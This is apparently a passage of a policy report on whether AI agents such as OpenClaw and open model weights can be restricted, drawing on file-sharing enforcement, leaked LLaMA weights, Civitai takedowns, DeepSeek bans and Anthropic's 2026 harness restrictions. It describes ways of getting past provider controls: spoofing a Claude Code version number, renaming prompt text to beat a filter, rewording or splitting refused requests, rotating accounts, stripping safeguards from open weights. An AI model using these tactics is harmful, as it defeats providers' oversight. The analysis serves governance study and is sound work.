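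Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to two theories. She wrote that a provider could now sell a connection to someone who says a rival has just cut them off for years of piracy, and still face no liability. In 1998, Congress had offered providers legal protection if they had a policy for terminating repeat infringers, and Sotomayor thought the ruling made that offer worthless.

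The decision also unsettles part of the law under which Napster lost. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) observes that the majority seemingly rejected the test of knowledge plus material contribution, on which the contributory claim against Napster had rested. The decision left the law on vicarious claims alone. An appeals court had already cleared Cox of vicarious liability because it earned the same flat fee whatever its subscribers did, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. A company that ran a central index, profited from pirated music and could remove it might therefore still lose on a vicarious claim.

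Record companies and studios soon dropped similar cases against other providers. RCN, which says its case is the last of its kind from the major labels, has asked a court to dismiss it (Van der Sar, *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*). It is now harder to win a copyright case against any technology company, including an AI company, over what its users do (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Congress could restore broader liability.

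### When the legal service became easier

The studies of Sweden, France and Britain all suggest that enforcement works better when people have a legal alternative. Buying songs from iTunes was more convenient than buying a whole album on disc, but illegal downloads were still free. Streaming narrowed the price gap. Spotify, which opened to the public in 2008, offered a huge catalogue free with advertising, without the mislabelled files and viruses common on file-sharing networks.

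In *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015) found from changes in Spotify use that the service displaced piracy but also paid downloads. About 137 streams displaced one track sale. At their figures of $0.007 a stream and $0.82 a sale, those streams brought in about 96 cents, so the industry roughly broke even.

This suggests that a legal substitute reduces piracy for longer than the fear of lawsuits does. People who still preferred the legal service had no reason to return to piracy when a lawsuit campaign ended. To offer that substitute, copyright owners had to change what they sold and accept a lower price for each play. Streaming and enforcement may well have helped each other, since the British blocks moved people towards subscription services that already existed. These studies cannot show how much of the long-term decline in music piracy came from each.

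### Where the comparison with agents holds

Like Gnutella and BitTorrent, OpenClaw has no central operator to close down. Removing OpenClaw alone would probably achieve as little as blocking The Pirate Bay alone did, because users could move to Hermes Agent or another rival. Restricting most of the good alternatives at once could work much better, if the remaining ones were noticeably worse.

Once downloaded, a shared song will play for years on a computer with no internet connection. An agent that uses a hosted model needs the provider's servers at every step, just as each Napster search needed Napster's servers. Switching to an open-weights model at home removes that dependence, much as Gnutella removed the need for a central index, though the user may have to accept a weaker model.

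Unlike a song, an agent needs updates, so its maintainers keep some influence over copies they do not control. However, an agent works just as well if nobody else runs it, whereas each person who stopped sharing files made the network slightly less useful to everyone else.

Copyright owners had advantages that people harmed by agents usually lack. They knew which songs they owned, had money for lawyers and could join a network to see which addresses were sharing their music. Victims of a malicious skill may not know that an agent was involved, and someone who finds an exposed copy of OpenClaw cannot tell from that alone whether its owner is doing anything wrong.

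File-sharing software and AI agents also differ in how much of their use is harmful. A trial court found that as much as 87% of the files on Napster might be copyrighted, so any fall in total use was likely to reduce infringement. Most people who run OpenClaw want it for ordinary work, so halving its use could leave nearly all the fraud in place. For the same reason, an inducement claim against OpenClaw's developers would be difficult unless they had promoted unlawful uses, as Grokster and StreamCast did.

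The lesson from streaming may apply best to preventing accidents. Most people who pirated music wanted to hear it, and Spotify let them do that legally. Likewise, most people who exposed an OpenClaw control panel wanted an assistant, and a hosted or isolated agent that is easier to set up could give them one with less risk. A hosted service would be a poor substitute for people who chose OpenClaw to keep control of their data, and fraudsters would have no reason to switch to one that blocks fraud.

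## Can released or leaked AI model weights be taken back?

OpenClaw's users can switch to open-weights models, so the effect of restricting APIs depends partly on whether anyone can withdraw such a model once people have it. A model's weights are numbers stored in files that are easy to copy. The smallest version of Meta's language model LLaMA takes up two files, of 9.98 and 3.5 gigabytes, on the *llama-7b* page of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. A person with a 100-megabit home connection could download both in about 18 minutes.

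### Meta's takedown notices for LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who asked for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The package held four models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, and others soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

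Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies of LLaMA. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) named one GitHub repository but also covered its forks, and GitHub processed the notice against the entire network of 403 repositories. Unlike OpenClaw's maintainers, Meta could claim infringement because it had never given the public permission to share LLaMA.

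The notices did not stop people from sharing the files over BitTorrent. In June 2023, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They asked Meta for information about the leak, but by then neither they nor Meta could take the files back.

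Copies also remained on mainstream sites. One Hugging Face user's copy of the 7-billion-parameter model was downloaded 193,615 times in a month in early 2025. In June 2026, more than three years after the leak, Hugging Face showed 189,033 monthly downloads. Monthly downloads had hardly fallen, even though newer models had long since overtaken this one. The figures don't show how many people downloaded the model, since automated systems can fetch the same file many times. According to the page, only people to whom Meta has already granted access should use the files.

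In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses, so it probably stopped caring about these copies of the old one. The case therefore doesn't show how much a determined copyright owner could have removed from large websites over several years.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its withdrawal

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that Runway created with funding from Stability AI. Its developers trained it on LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and captions. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that they had found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. David Thiel, who wrote the report, said that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly those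 without safeguards that people often used to make abusive images (Fortune, 2023).

The collection's owners published a cleaned-up version in August 2024, but this did not change models that developers had already trained on the old one. At the end of that month, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) suggests that the removal was prompted by questions from its writers, AI safety specialists who had been asking Hugging Face why it still hosted the model. Hugging Face told them that it had not taken the model down itself.

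The model had been the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than 6 million downloads in the month before it disappeared. Civitai, a rival site, kept offering it along with hundreds of models based on it. Users soon restored it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* page links to a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a match means the copy is exact.

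*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. If the two counts are comparable, downloads had roughly halved, but the withdrawal shouldn't get all the credit for that. Flux, a strong new rival, came out in the same month Runway removed the model. Some of the fall may also have come from old programs that kept requesting the file from an address that no longer worked.

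Runway could control only its own page. Hugging Face and Civitai could have deleted the copies on their sites, but a Civitai spokesperson said the company would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. The withdrawal might have achieved more if both sites had deleted their copies, for the same reason that British providers had more success when they blocked many pirate sites at once.

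### Card companies and Civitai

Civitai changed its rules in 2025 under pressure from its card payment processors. Many of the models on the site are adapters, small add-ons that teach a larger model such as Stable Diffusion a particular style or face. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate real people, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined closely, 96% imitated women, and many were apparently meant for making nonconsensual sexual images, which Civitai's terms already prohibited.

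In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped anyone from making money from content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The changes did not satisfy its card processor, which withdrew on 22 May, a day before the agreed date. Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that it expected to accept cryptocurrency and bank payments within a week and cards again the following month.

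Civitai also announced in May that it would ban all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited its payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. A similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornography and models of celebrities under the same pressure.

Card companies could not delete weights, but they could threaten Civitai's income, and their pressure achieved more than years of criticism and Civitai's own terms had. But the pressure reached only Civitai. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organised on Discord, downloaded models before the ban took effect and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

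*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found 33,804 adapters flagged as depicting real people, so the copies on Hugging Face came to about 15% of that number. The ban did not necessarily eliminate the other 85%, since people may have kept copies on their own computers or shared them privately. People saving models in a hurry also probably started with the popular ones, which matter more than their number suggests.

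*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) looked at a wider range of image models across eight sites. It counted 23,947 models advertised for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, including many that merely copied a studio's cartoon characters. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, an archive site with no published content policy gained a huge batch of Civitai models. By May 2026 the archive listed 8,318 of the models in the study, of which Civitai had banned 997, about 12%.

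The 12% does not measure the proportion of banned models that survived, which is unknown because nobody has counted the ones that disappeared from every site. The April rules did little to stop new uploads. People added 451 models of the kinds in the study to Civitai in April and 446 in May.

The archive still depends on other companies. About a quarter of its entries point to files on Hugging Face, where Wang, Xu and Lin traced 3,820 such files to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could remove many of the copies that are easiest to get by acting against a few hundred accounts. Wang, Xu and Lin propose that sites share the hashes of models they have banned, so that each site can recognise exact copies of files another has removed. This would catch unchanged re-uploads but miss altered copies, which have different hashes.

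### What the DeepSeek bans covered

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025 in two forms. It offered a free app and website, which sent users' text to its own servers, and it published the weights under the MIT licence. The company's privacy policy stated that it kept the information it collected on servers in China. Several governments acted within weeks:

| Where | When | What the measure covered | What remained available |
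|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data | The weights |
| South Korea | February 2025 | New downloads of the app, and official computers | Apps already on people's phones, and the weights |
| Australia and Taiwan | Early 2025 | Government devices | The app on private devices, and the weights |
| New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia | By February 2025 | State-owned devices | The app on private devices, and the weights |
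| US federal civilian agencies | Made public in October 2026 | DeepSeek products, and other companies' products built with DeepSeek | All private use |

Italy's data protection authority went furthest in 2025. DeepSeek argued that it did not operate in Italy, that European data law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the app stores. The authority rejected these arguments and imposed its order, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. In South Korea, people who already had the app could keep using it, and the data protection agency could only advise them to be careful and not to enter personal information (Fortune, 2025). GZERO Media noted that users could also get around a national ban with a virtual private network, which hides their location.

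It made some sense not to restrict the weights. Most of these governments worried that sensitive data would end up in China. Someone who runs the weights on a computer in Milan sends no data to DeepSeek, although an agent that uses the model can still leak data in other ways. A ban on the app or on DeepSeek's servers addresses that worry directly, and governments can enforce it through app stores and their own IT departments.

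The American order of 2026 is broader. It dates from late July, and the Department of Homeland Security made its notice public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Its reasons included the servers in China and the risk of the Chinese government obtaining sensitive data, as Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*. But agencies must also remove other companies' products developed using DeepSeek (SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*, 2026), which could include a product that runs a modified copy of the weights on an American server.

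Products built on DeepSeek's models are hard to track, Udinmwen (2026) observes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. The order also does not cover private computers or personal use. A supplier may not know which model a subcontractor started from. Agencies can at least ask about this in their contracts and drop a supplier that lies, but a government has no comparable leverage over a person with a downloaded file at home.

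### Why licences and safeguards bind weakly

Developers often publish weights with a list of forbidden uses. Meta's licence for Llama 4 prohibits uses including spam, fake reviews and impersonating people without their consent. Large companies usually comply with such terms because they have lawyers and something to lose. A fraudster who runs the model at home sends no requests to Meta, so Meta has no record of the use and probably never learns of the breach.

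The licence is also a weak basis for a lawsuit against someone who never accepted it. A person who downloads leaked weights has made no contract with the developer, so the developer must rely on copyright. Lawyers have disputed whether copyright protects weights, because a computer calculates the numbers during training and no human author chooses them.

With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Runway faced a different obstacle, the model's licence. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M forbids a range of harmful uses but lets people redistribute the weights if they pass on the same restrictions, so the people who restored the model to Hugging Face were mostly doing what Runway had permitted. The licence also reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely, but the model files contain no mechanism for doing so.

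Developers mainly safeguard a model by training it to refuse certain requests and by supplying separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards. Many people who adapt image models don't include the filter. Wang, Xu and Lin found that only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in their collection came with the Safety Checker, the most widely available filter for this type of model.

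Researchers have tried to make safeguards last longer. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined defences that had looked strong in earlier tests and found that small changes to the test conditions could make them fail. A defence may still fail against attacks its inventors didn't anticipate, and a model's developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

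O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about biological threats out of the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models performed about as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted relearning the missing subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, and did much better than earlier defences.

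The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their input, which is a weakness for agents because an agent with a search tool can fetch such information itself. Filtering also suits specialised knowledge better than general skills. A developer can leave out papers about dangerous viruses, but a model that has never seen ordinary programming or email would be useless as an assistant, and the skills it learns from them can also be used for fraud and hacking.

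Wang, Xu and Lin recommend that model-sharing sites and API companies run filters on their own servers, where users cannot switch them off. Two API companies offered 3,930 of the models in the study, so these filters could affect many people who don't want to run a model themselves, but would not affect downloaded copies.

### Judging a release by what it adds

If nobody can take weights back, the decision to publish them matters a great deal. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge open weights by their marginal risk:

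**marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk from what is already available**

Suppose people with a search engine and textbooks succeed at a harmful task 10% of the time, and people who also have an open model succeed 12% of the time. The model's marginal risk is then two percentage points, even if its answers are alarmingly detailed. A demonstration of those answers shows little about marginal risk unless someone has also tested what people can do without the model.

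Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for such an assessment: identifying the threat, estimating the risk that exists without open models, examining existing defences, looking for evidence of added risk, considering how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and stating any assumptions and uncertainties. They applied these steps to earlier research on misuse, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the research was not good enough to establish how much risk open models added.

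In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) brought together 18 people from AI companies, universities and civil society who had often disagreed about open models. They agreed that developers should weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, including cheaper research and less concentration of power. They had seen no compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model that it clearly should not have, though they called this judgement tentative. They also warned that small models, some of them designed for harm, needed closer attention.

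Sexual deepfakes are probably the clearest case of added risk. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, but it took skill and time. Companies that run closed image generators can filter requests and results, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, while a person with an open model and a good home computer can make images without those filters. The thousands of adapters on Civitai suggest that many people took advantage of this.

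Critics of the marginal-risk test reply that small additions accumulate. If each release raises the risk by 5%, an assessor who compares each model only with the previous one may approve them all. After 14 releases the risk has nearly doubled (1.05^14 = 1.98), and after 30 it is more than four times the original level. The baseline rises with each approval because the approved model becomes part of what is already available. An assessor could catch the cumulative increase by also comparing each model with what was available at a fixed date, such as the start of 2024.

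A baseline that includes existing models can also give almost any company an excuse to release its own. Once one company has published a capable model, a second can truthfully claim that its similar model adds very little. But leaving existing models out of the baseline would be just as misleading, because the first company's weights would still be on the internet even if the second company released nothing. Bateman and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as an open research question.

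In its simple form, the test also doesn't account for whether a mistake can be undone. Suppose a company believes there is a 5% chance that its new model is far more dangerous than it expects. If it offers the model through an API, it can close access after a bad month, but if it publishes the weights, the danger lasts as long as someone finds the model useful. Two releases with the same expected risk in their first month can therefore carry very different risks over several years, so a developer needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before opening an API.

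In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, considered these arguments and reported that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act if the risks grew. President Biden had asked for the report in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to publish open models.

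### Open weights in late 2026

The best open-weights models in late 2026 come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best publicly available closed models. Leading American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the gap between open and closed models at about a year in late 2024 and at an average of three months in October 2025, though it used different methods for the two estimates.

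Open models reach each level of ability months after closed ones do. Willison regarded Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as a turning point for reliable agents, and it helped make OpenClaw popular. If the gap between open and closed models is less than a year, people can now download a model at least as good, and no company can later withdraw it.

American companies publish open models too. By late September 2026 Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to complete tasks as an agent. Willison welcomed its Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on the Llama models' terms. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, so Meta does not have even the limited legal control over Muse Glimmer that it kept over Llama.

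Hardware still limits what people can run at home. A rough estimate of the memory a model needs is:

**memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Developers usually publish weights with 16 bits or fewer per parameter. Users can store them at lower precision, often 4 bits, with a small loss of quality.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
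| LLaMA, smallest version (2023) | 6.7 billion | 13 GB | 3 GB |
| Muse Glimmer (2026) | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | about 1 trillion | about 2,000 GB | about 500 GB |

The figures leave out the memory a model needs for a long conversation. Even so, a good desktop computer can run Muse Glimmer at 4 bits, and so can the Mac minis that people bought for OpenClaw, if they have enough memory. Kimi K2.5, which *Agents of Chaos* used, needs a powerful server that few people own.

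Most people who want to use the strongest open models rent a server or pay a hosting company, and these providers can refuse customers or comply with court orders. This gives less control than a closed model's API, because many companies can host the same weights and customers can switch companies while keeping the same model. Smaller models also keep improving, so a task that needs a rented server this year may run on a desktop next year.

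## Can AI companies cut off agents that use their models?

A company that offers a model through an API can cut off an agent's access to it. An agent such as OpenClaw sends the model a new request at every step of a task, and the company can refuse the next one. Meta and Runway lost this kind of control once people had copied their models' weights. In 2026 Anthropic restricted how its subscribers could run OpenClaw on its Claude models. It cited cost and capacity rather than safety, but the episode is still the best evidence of what happens when a provider makes a popular agent harder to use.

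### What a provider can see and do

Every API request comes with a key, a long password that belongs to a particular account. The provider also receives whatever the harness puts in the request, such as the user's message, notes from the agent's memory and the results of earlier tool calls. If the agent is sorting email, those results include the emails.

Providers have a harder time telling which harness sent the request. They can check the name and version the program reports, the standing instructions it sends to the model (the system prompt), or the pattern of traffic. But software on the user's machine produces all of these, so the user can change them. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic*, some requests made with a subscription login include a Claude Code version number, which Anthropic uses to decide which models to allow. If Anthropic rejects the number as too old,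 OpenClaw copies the right one from the error message and tries again.

The table lists the main controls. The rate limits come from Anthropic documentation that Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, collected in May.

| Control | How a provider uses it | How a user might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the account | Links each request to a key and a customer | Use several accounts or someone else's key |
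| Recognise the harness | Checks labels, instructions and traffic | Change the labels and wording |
| Limit the rate | Allows from 50 requests a minute in Anthropic's lowest tier to 4,000 in its highest | Wait, or spread requests over several accounts |
| Raise the price | Charges for each token instead of a flat fee | Switch to a cheaper model |
| Refuse a request | Filters the text, or trains the model to decline | Reword the request or split up the task |
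| Close the account | Slows, suspends and finally ends access | Open a new account or change provider |

A provider can't see the user's machine. It can see that the model output a command to delete a file, but it learns whether the harness deleted the file only if the harness sends back the result. It also can't inspect code in a skill that runs without being sent to the model, and the most reliable attacks in Wang and colleagues' tests used such code.

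An AI company also cannot see the requests an agent sends to other companies' models. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, sees this as an advantage for privacy, because no single company has a complete record of a user who rotates between models. A fraudster could also rotate between models to split a job into parts that each look harmless.

### Anthropic's restrictions, January to October 2026

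Claude subscribers pay Anthropic a flat fee, from $20 to $200 a month on the main individual plans, while API customers pay for each token. Some people used a subscription login to run outside harnesses, and a busy agent could use far more tokens than the fee covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put the cost of one OpenClaw agent working all day at $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices. That looks high, because the runaway agent that Akhond and colleagues described used about 2 million tokens in six hours, a rate that would cost at most $600 a day at the Claude Opus prices The Next Web quotes.

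In early January, Anthropic began to block outside harnesses that posed as Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said these programs produced unusual traffic without the usage data Anthropic relied on for debugging and support (PiunikaWeb, *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections*, 2026). The new filters also banned some accounts by mistake, as Shihipar acknowledged in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. Anthropic then lifted the bans it knew about.

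One of the blocked programs was OpenCode, an open-source programming agent. Its developers quickly released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions instead. In February OpenAI officially let subscribers use their subscriptions with OpenCode and two similar tools, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. In March Anthropic sent legal demands to OpenCode, whose developers then removed the Claude login from their code.

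Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would stop covering OpenClaw and other outside harnesses on 4 April, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). Subscribers could still use Claude with OpenClaw if they paid API prices or bought extra usage. To soften the change, Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin tried to negotiate, but by their account they delayed the change by only a week.

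The rules were confusing for weeks afterwards. Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger's account for "suspicious" activity and restored it within hours, after his post about it went viral (dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*). He then wrote on the programmers' forum Hacker News that a senior Anthropic employee had publicly allowed OpenClaw to work through Claude Code's own command-line program. He had changed OpenClaw's default settings to save tokens when it ran this way, but Anthropic still blocked parts of its system prompt. Others were getting past the filter with "a few renames", which he refused to do.

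In mid-May Anthropic announced that, from 15 June, subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 to spend on outside agents at API prices. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) quotes the developer Theo Browne, who warned users of several other tools that their usage would fall to a twenty-fifth of its previous level. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June. According to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), use through outside apps still counted towards subscription limits.

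Anthropic's treatment of a harness depended on how it connected. OpenClaw could pass its requests to an installed copy of Claude Code, which used the owner's subscription. In July, a user who signed in to Claude directly from a harness called Pi saw a warning of per-token charges, according to Invidious Musings' blog post *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to several subscriptions. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own products and allows the company to enforce this without notice.

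### Cost or competition?

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) that Anthropic's "subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was giving priority to customers who used its own products and API.

Cherny said that outside harnesses often missed the savings from prompt caching. An agent sends much of the same text at every step, and a provider can store the processed version to avoid processing it again. This works only while the beginning of the request stays the same.

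Caching can save a lot of money. Suppose an agent sends the same 20,000 tokens at each of 50 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so the agent's owner would pay $4 without caching. With caching, the owner would pay 10 cents to store the text at the first step and about 20 cents to reuse it at the other 49, or about 30 cents in all. These are Anthropic's prices, not its own costs, but they suggest why a wasteful harness on a flat fee could be a problem.

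Critics saw the April change as an attempt to favour Anthropic's own products. The subscription still covered Claude Code but no longer covered its rivals. The change also came seven weeks after OpenAI announced that it had hired Steinberger. According to The Next Web, Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then moving to "lock out open source". The Council on Foreign Relations observed that Anthropic had made the open-source tool less convenient while improving its own agent.

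The evidence fits both explanations. On 6 May Anthropic took over all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre and raised its usage limits the same day (Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026)), which suggests it had been short of computing power. It doubled one of Claude Code's limits, but it also raised the API limits for Opus, which could benefit OpenClaw users. But an outside harness that caches well should cost Anthropic about as much as Claude Code does, so a rule based purely on cost would have treated the two alike.

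A company's motive for cutting off an agent matters because competition law may limit its freedom to refuse service to rivals. When Meta blocked other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, the Italian competition authority and the European Commission imposed interim measures, FitzGerald reports. A provider that cut off an agent for safety reasons might have to show that it had applied the same standard to its own agents.

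### Where OpenClaw's users could go

OpenClaw's design makes it easy to leave a provider. FitzGerald explains that a user can change models with a one-line command, and that the agent's memory and its connections to email and other services stay on the user's machine. OpenClaw's documentation also lists subscriptions from OpenAI and three Chinese providers that work with the agent.

Competitors encouraged people to move. On 27 March, about a week before the April change took effect, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) explained how to switch to open models, run on a hosting company's servers or entirely at home. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that after the May announcement, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its programming agent, and that some Claude users said they were switching to it. Axios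 expected every provider to move away from unlimited use eventually, so people who switched to another flat-fee plan may face the same problem again.

Price was probably the strongest reason to consider a Chinese model. An agent can use 5 to 30 times as many tokens on a task as a chat conversation does. The Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates that Chinese models can cost a twentieth to a fifth as much as American ones, so a $200 monthly bill might fall to between $10 and $40. The gap may since have narrowed among the cheapest models. By late 2026 Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 cost 10 cents per million input tokens for shorter prompts, a fortieth of the price of Opus 5.5, so people could also save money without leaving Anthropic.

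The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in early April the six most used models in the world by tokens were all Chinese. This figure can't be used to estimate how many people left because of Anthropic's new charge, because there is no comparable figure from before the change. Public complaints are also of little help, since people who accept a higher bill rarely post about it.

Some developers kept Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, but replaced Anthropic's model. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes workarounds they used to run it on cheaper models, including OpenAI's.

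Switching models can also make an agent less safe. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted false memories much better than the other three models. Raising its price could therefore push careful users towards a model that attackers can fool more easily.

### How much use would a block stop?

Anthropic never fully cut off OpenClaw, so nobody has observed the effect of a complete block. We can estimate it roughly by using the accounting formula from the beginning with assumed percentages. We assume that 80% of OpenClaw's use depends on companies that offer models online. The agent might be blocked by one company with 40% of that use, or by a group of companies with 90%. We also assume that either 30% of the blocked use moves elsewhere (low switching) or 90% does (high switching).

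| Who blocks OpenClaw | Use stopped with low switching (30%) | Use stopped with high switching (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| One company with 40% of online model use | 22% | 3% |
| A group with 90% of online model use | 50% | 7% |

If only one company blocks the agent, the high-switching case is more realistic, because rivals would welcome its customers. People who stay with the same provider but disguise the harness also count as having switched, since the block doesn't stop them.

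A joint block would leave users with fewer good options, so switching might fall towards the lower figure. But a group with 90% of the market would probably have to include Chinese companies, whose government promotes agents, and any company that stayed out would have a good chance of winning customers. A narrower block might find more support. For example, companies could agree to refuse accounts they had caught running scams, but not everyone who uses OpenClaw.

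### Controls that exist, and whom they stop

Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for governing a model during use rather than training. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or identifying accounts. Seven, such as cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, help verify what happened. The other seven enforce restrictions, using tools such as filters, rate limits and account suspension.

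Ansari rated each mechanism as deployable now, about two to three years away, five to ten years away, or speculative. A mechanism counted as deployable now if a major provider already used the underlying technology commercially. Fifteen of the twenty met this test. Ansari relied mostly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reviewed Amazon's less closely.

A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If one-point differences count as complete disagreements, kappa falls to 0.53. Seven mechanisms are too few for either number to be precise.

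A high rating means that the technology is on the market, not that it works against someone trying to evade it. Anthropic had a working filter for OpenClaw's system prompt, for instance, but a few renames could defeat it. Ansari therefore also assessed the mechanisms against different opponents, and judged thirteen of the twenty adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable one and three against a user with the resources of a state.

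The results were much worse when the opponent was the deployer, the party that runs the model and serves it to users. None of the mechanisms was rated adequate against a state-level deployer, and seventeen were rated inadequate. Almost all of these controls depend on the deployer's cooperation because it operates the meters, filters and off-switch.

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no company can slow or suspend their use. Ansari rates commercial providers and treats home use as a gap. Someone who retrains an open model to stop it from refusing requests, but runs it on a rented service, is easier to control because the hosting company can still filter the output or close the account.

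### Resold access and identity checks

If one provider cuts off an attacker, the attacker could turn to an open model or buy access from a reseller. A reseller opens accounts or obtains stolen keys, then charges other people to send requests through them. The provider sees only the account holder. It can ban the account if it notices abuse, but the reseller can move customers to another account. Anthropic's terms prohibit reselling Claude, so the company has grounds to close such an account, but the terms give it no way to identify the people behind it.

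One response is to check customers' identities, as banks do. Ansari discusses an earlier proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require this of companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. Such checks would be harder for API companies, because training a large model involves a few big customers and long jobs, while an API handles huge numbers of small, automated requests. Some identification already takes place. For example, Anthropic's privacy policy allows for the collection of identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances.

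Even an accurate check would turn away many honest people if few customers were fraudsters. Suppose a provider has 1 million customers, including 1,000 fraudsters, and a check catches 80% of the fraudsters but wrongly rejects 1% of everyone else. It would reject 800 fraudsters and 9,990 honest customers. A quick appeals process would help honest customers, especially those without standard identity documents. Fraudsters could still pay someone who would pass the check to open an account for them, though that would at least raise their costs.

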